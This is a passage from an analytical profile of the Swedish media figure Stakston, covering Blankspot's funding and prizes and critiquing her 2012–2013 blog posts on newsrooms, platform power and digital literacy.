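Small donors can also have influence, which Stakston discusses less. The 5,000 people who paid for the Afghanistan project had chosen a politically charged subject, and many probably had firm views on the deportations. A report that disappointed them could have cost the site a good deal of money. Publishing the accounts does little to counter this pressure, because everyone already knows who the donors are and what they care about.

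### The prizes and the later site

In 2015 Stakston, Schibbye and Resare were nominated for Stora Journalistpriset, one of Sweden's leading journalism awards, for their work on the Blank Spot Project. The site had published its first reports only that autumn, so the nomination must have been based largely on the idea and the way the founders had financed it.

Stakston won the prize in 2022, together with Schibbye and Patrik Arnesson. The award was apparently for "Cards of Qatar", a project about migrant workers who died in Qatar before that year's football World Cup. Stakston discussed the project's PR success in the 2023 podcast interview. A journalism prize was unusual for someone who had spent most of her career in PR. It also fits her Nordicom essay, in which she told journalists that good reporting would not find an audience without marketing.

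Blankspot still describes itself as reader-funded. Memberships and donations pay for its work, and the site carries no advertising. Members can still follow reporters' field notes and contribute what they know. Its coverage has widened. An undated profile by PamPam, a map-based guide that includes Blankspot among Europe's independent media, mentions reporting from the Sahel, Central Asia and Roma settlements in Sweden, as well as on digital rights. Resare was not among the 2022 prizewinners, and it is unclear whether he still had a role at the site by then. Stakston appears to have remained its executive director into 2026.

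## Later writing on digital power, democracy and AI

Stakston had begun to doubt some of what she had told companies and politicians about social media before she ran a news site. In the 2008 article on marketing in a recession, Stakston and Strandh described sharing values and experiences as a "profoundly human behaviour" that social media supported. They claimed it cut through differences of age, gender, place, background and political values. Five years later she was asking who held power online and who had been left out. Most of the evidence for this change comes from two blog posts, one from around New Year 2013 and one from August that year.

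### The retrospective on 2012

The first post closes a six-part series on how digitalisation changed the communications industry between 2007 and 2012. In the series, 2008 is the year of the blog, 2009 is the year of Twitter, and 2012 is titled "Allt på en gång" (everything at once). By then most marketing departments had a few Facebook pages and Twitter accounts, and often a blog. Much of the post is an ordinary trade review covering podcasts, Instagram and Felix Baumgartner's jump for Red Bull, but the passages on newsrooms are sharper.

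Stakston argues that a Twitter storm needs traditional media to reach full strength. She blames newsrooms' hunger for traffic, which she calls the "click monster". Editors see that online arguments bring readers, so journalists now try to start talking points as well as pick them up from social media. People who comment without pay, among whom she counts herself, are flattered and join in. She thinks they may just as often be "useful idiots", and tells everyone to consider whose agenda they are serving. Some journalists also treat a discussion as fact because it suits their story, and forget to check the sources.

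The incentive she describes is believable, but she doesn't trace any storm from the first tweet to the front page, so it is unclear how often newsrooms started the storms and how often they only reported them. The only journalist she names in this passage is Niklas Svensson of the tabloid Expressen. She presents him as a reporter who worked largely on Twitter and tested the limits of the role, but she doesn't accuse him of starting any storms.

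Her most detailed example of social media feeding the news is a benign one. Svenska Dagbladet had won the innovation category of Stora Journalistpriset for Räntekartan, an interactive map of mortgage rates reported by readers. Martin Jönsson, then the paper's editor-in-chief, had written that nearly all its projects of this kind began as "digital seeds". Stakston points out that the seed for Räntekartan came from a company, because Claes Hemberg, an economist at the online bank Avanza, had started the Twitter campaign #sägdinränta (say your rate) that spring.

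Stakston approves of the campaign and says Avanza has a small part in the prize. She wants newspapers to be open about such influences, and wonders how they will keep checking sources when something suddenly takes off on Twitter. She had just warned her readers about serving other people's agendas, and here a newspaper had taken up a subject that a financial company had put into circulation, though the map was probably useful to borrowers. Her remedy was openness about where the idea came from, and she later proposed much the same for large donors to journalism.

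She is also relaxed about the subjects of news stories taking control from the press. In February 2012 the royal court published its own picture of Crown Princess Victoria and Prince Daniel taking their newborn daughter home from hospital. Stakston quotes a post on JMW's blog, according to which the media "just have to dance along". Publishing the picture was good PR, but it also meant that the people in the news chose how they appeared in it. Just before this passage, she worries that journalists have lost their self-confidence and that this threatens investigative and foreign reporting, but she doesn't connect this loss of confidence with the subjects of stories taking control.

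### The enthusiasts and the internet companies

Stakston also criticises her own side. She describes a debate that swung between the utopian visions of "us web enthusiasts" and the nearly dystopian warnings of sceptics, especially those in established positions of power. In her view, the belief that only the nerd could improve society had become embarrassingly ignorant of history, and most citizens probably felt as powerless as before. She still believed in the technology's possibilities, and mainly regretted the effect of the enthusiasts' rhetoric. She suspects that their big words about a communications revolution sometimes made people dismiss those possibilities.

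She quotes a much harsher critic, Paul Frigyes, who wrote in the newspaper Dagens Nyheter about the Stockholm conference Webbdagarna. He called the event a toxic mixture of idealistic visions, excitement about technology and crass commercialism. The closing speaker was Joakim Jardenberg, who had contributed to *Politik 2.0*. Frigyes argued that such events gave the internet giants legitimacy, and that the giants' greatest PR achievement was making global expansion and the pursuit of profit look like a religious revival.

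Stakston thinks the article captures the mood of 2012 and recalls the web boom around the turn of the millennium. But she attributes the change in attitude to the declining importance of experts like herself, because people who have learned to use the web no longer need pioneers to guide them. She may well be right. A reader of Stakston and Strandh's article had already remarked in February 2009 that consultants in digital media were often "quite behind" on new platforms. But her explanation doesn't answer Frigyes, who was writing about the power of companies such as Google.

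She writes about Facebook as an adviser to business. She says the purchase of Instagram, the billion users and the "sponsored stories" (advertisements built on users' own activity) all send the right signals to shareholders, and adds that companies still have a lot of fun to look forward to on the platform. She mentions the reaction to Instagram's new terms of use in late 2012 and the interest in Flickr as an alternative, but does not say whether the critics were right. At this point she criticized newsrooms and enthusiasts, but hardly criticized the companies that owned the platforms.

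Stakston comes closest to warning about dependence on platforms in a passage on blogs, which she added on 5 January. Journalists now referred to Twitter as constantly as they had once referred to blogs, and many opinion writers had stopped blogging, which she considered a serious mistake. Tweets and Facebook posts are short-lived, while a blog works as a database that journalists consult in their research, and anyone who wants influence needs a publishing platform of their own. She also thought the bloggers' retreat confirmed citizen journalists' greatest weakness compared with the traditional media, their lack of persistence.

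Her concern here is visibility, but the advice is also relevant to power, because a writer with a separate archive is less exposed when a platform changes what it shows. Blank Spot later followed the advice only in part, publishing on its own site but holding most of its discussions with readers in closed Facebook groups.

Stakston was more hopeful about campaigns that began online. *Kony 2012*, a half-hour film about child soldiers in Uganda, had more than 100 million views. She calls for source criticism but does not dismiss the response as "slacktivism", activism that takes little more than a click. She argues that established organisations could use the sudden interest to show what they were already doing, and that vulnerable people need help that lasts. This is reasonable, but it requires those organisations to turn a few weeks of attention into lasting support. She later described the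 same difficulty for crowdfunded media after their first campaign.

Stakston ended with racism and online hate. In December an Instagram account that smeared teenagers had led to riots in Gothenburg, and the journalist Åsa Linderborg had spoken publicly about the abuse she received. Stakston believed this was the beginning of the end for such abuse, because it was finally being discussed openly and the year's strongest reactions showed that people tolerated less disrespect. Strong reactions could equally mean that there was more abuse. She said it was too early to analyse why so many people saw the Sweden Democrats as a relevant alternative.

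### The 2013 conference post

Power became her main subject on 14 August 2013, when she published the blog post *Makt och lögner som konferenstema* (Power and lies as a conference theme), which is in English despite its Swedish title. She wrote it for a blog relay leading up to The Conference, a yearly event in Malmö on media, technology and society. The organiser, Media Evolution, had chosen the theme "Power, Disruption and Lies".

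The previous writer in the relay was Lauren Anderson of Collaborative Consumption, an Australia-based organisation promoting access to goods over ownership. She had praised services such as Airbnb and the car-sharing company Zipcar for doing away with "the middleman and centralized power structures". She saw resistance from hotels and taxi lobbies mainly as a source of legal battles for the start-ups.

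In her 2013 post, Stakston accepts that disruption is powerful and necessary, but she expects everyone at the conference to agree already. She wants more attention paid to the other two words in the theme, because "even people that thrive on disruption strive for power. And lie." She also recalls that the British writer Ben Hammersley praised nerds at the previous year's conference, and that she wondered afterwards whether he really thought nobody else could develop society.

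Her first recommendation is to stop calling established politicians and business leaders stupid. She argues that they have understood everything the "geeky early adopters" did, at most slightly later. This is quite a change from *Politik 2.0*, which warned politicians that they would lose power if they failed to understand the digital revolution. It also makes the problem harder, because more lectures from consultants won't help if leaders already understand the technology and still don't share power.

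She then warns against underestimating power and money. The old players want to keep what they have, and the new ones will also hold on to their power and want to earn money. Her warning applies well to Anderson's examples, such as Airbnb. Airbnb may compete with hotels, but it is a middleman that takes a fee from the hosts and guests it connects, and the more of them use it, the harder it is for a rival to replace.

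Stakston doesn't make this argument, though, and she names no company that was already abusing its position. She argues from human nature, which explains why new players would want to keep their power but does little to explain why they would succeed. Hindman's finding that popular blogs attract still more visits, which Galaz had raised against *Politik 2.0*, better explains how an early lead lasts.

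The next post in the relay repeated her warning that new players would probably hold on to their power, apparently without disputing it. It also introduced her as coming from JMW, so she was still at the agency in August 2013.

### Digital skills as literacy

Stakston's last recommendation in the conference post is digital inclusion for everyone, which she considers as essential to development as reading and writing have long been. She had made the same comparison in the retrospective, where she mentioned what literacy means for individuals and society but applied it to staffing. She wrote that a company that lets one employee handle all its social media is like a person who constantly asks somebody else to read aloud instead of learning to read. She wanted managers to train the whole staff and to treat the cost as an investment in skills, beyond the marketing budget.

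The comparison is a good argument against the idea that a few experts can handle technology for everyone else. People who can't read depend on others to tell them what a text says, and are unlikely to notice when they are misled. Similarly, people without digital skills rely on others to find information or take part in a debate. In another post, undated but probably a little older, Stakston called digital skills a language everybody must know before an equal conversation can begin.

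It is less clear what a digitally literate person should be able to do. One reader of that older post wanted every manager and teacher to know what Facebook was and to have an account, which is a very low bar. The retrospective's emphasis on source criticism suggests a higher one. A person can use Twitter well and still help a newsroom stir up a storm, as Stakston thought she and other experienced commentators sometimes did.

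She also doesn't say who should do the teaching, what schools or the state should do, or who should pay. In the conference post, she writes of a "huge responsibility" towards friends, relatives, neighbours and colleagues. But mass literacy depended heavily on churches and compulsory schools, and informal help tends to reach people who already know somebody with the right skills.

The largest gap in the post's argument is that inclusion doesn't limit the power she warns about. Reading allows people to follow and criticise a newspaper, but it doesn't give them a share in owning one. Digital skills likewise help people use a platform and perhaps see through it, but the company still sets the rules, and every new user strengthens its position. Limiting that power would also require competition, regulation or some other control, and she proposes none of these. She does call for deeper structural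 thinking about how "we build societies, share knowledge and ensure democracy", but doesn't develop the idea.

Stakston did see that the people best placed to share their skills might not want to. In the older post she asked whether the first people to register Twitter accounts were willing to give up the power this had brought them. She called the question frightening, then answered that everyone simply had to learn the language. By August 2013 she was less sure and wondered whether hopes of a deeper change were a lie people told themselves, "since humans always will be humans".

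### After 2013

Her later work at Blankspot applied a narrower form of the same idea by teaching readers how journalism works. *In Sweden, Blankspot aims to cover underreported stories* quotes her as saying that the site had emphasised the need to "create a movement amongst the readers" since its crowdfunding campaign, before Sweden's lively debate about trust in the media. Her comment concerns the public's relationship with journalists, not how to govern platforms.

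Stakston has made no known public statement on AI.
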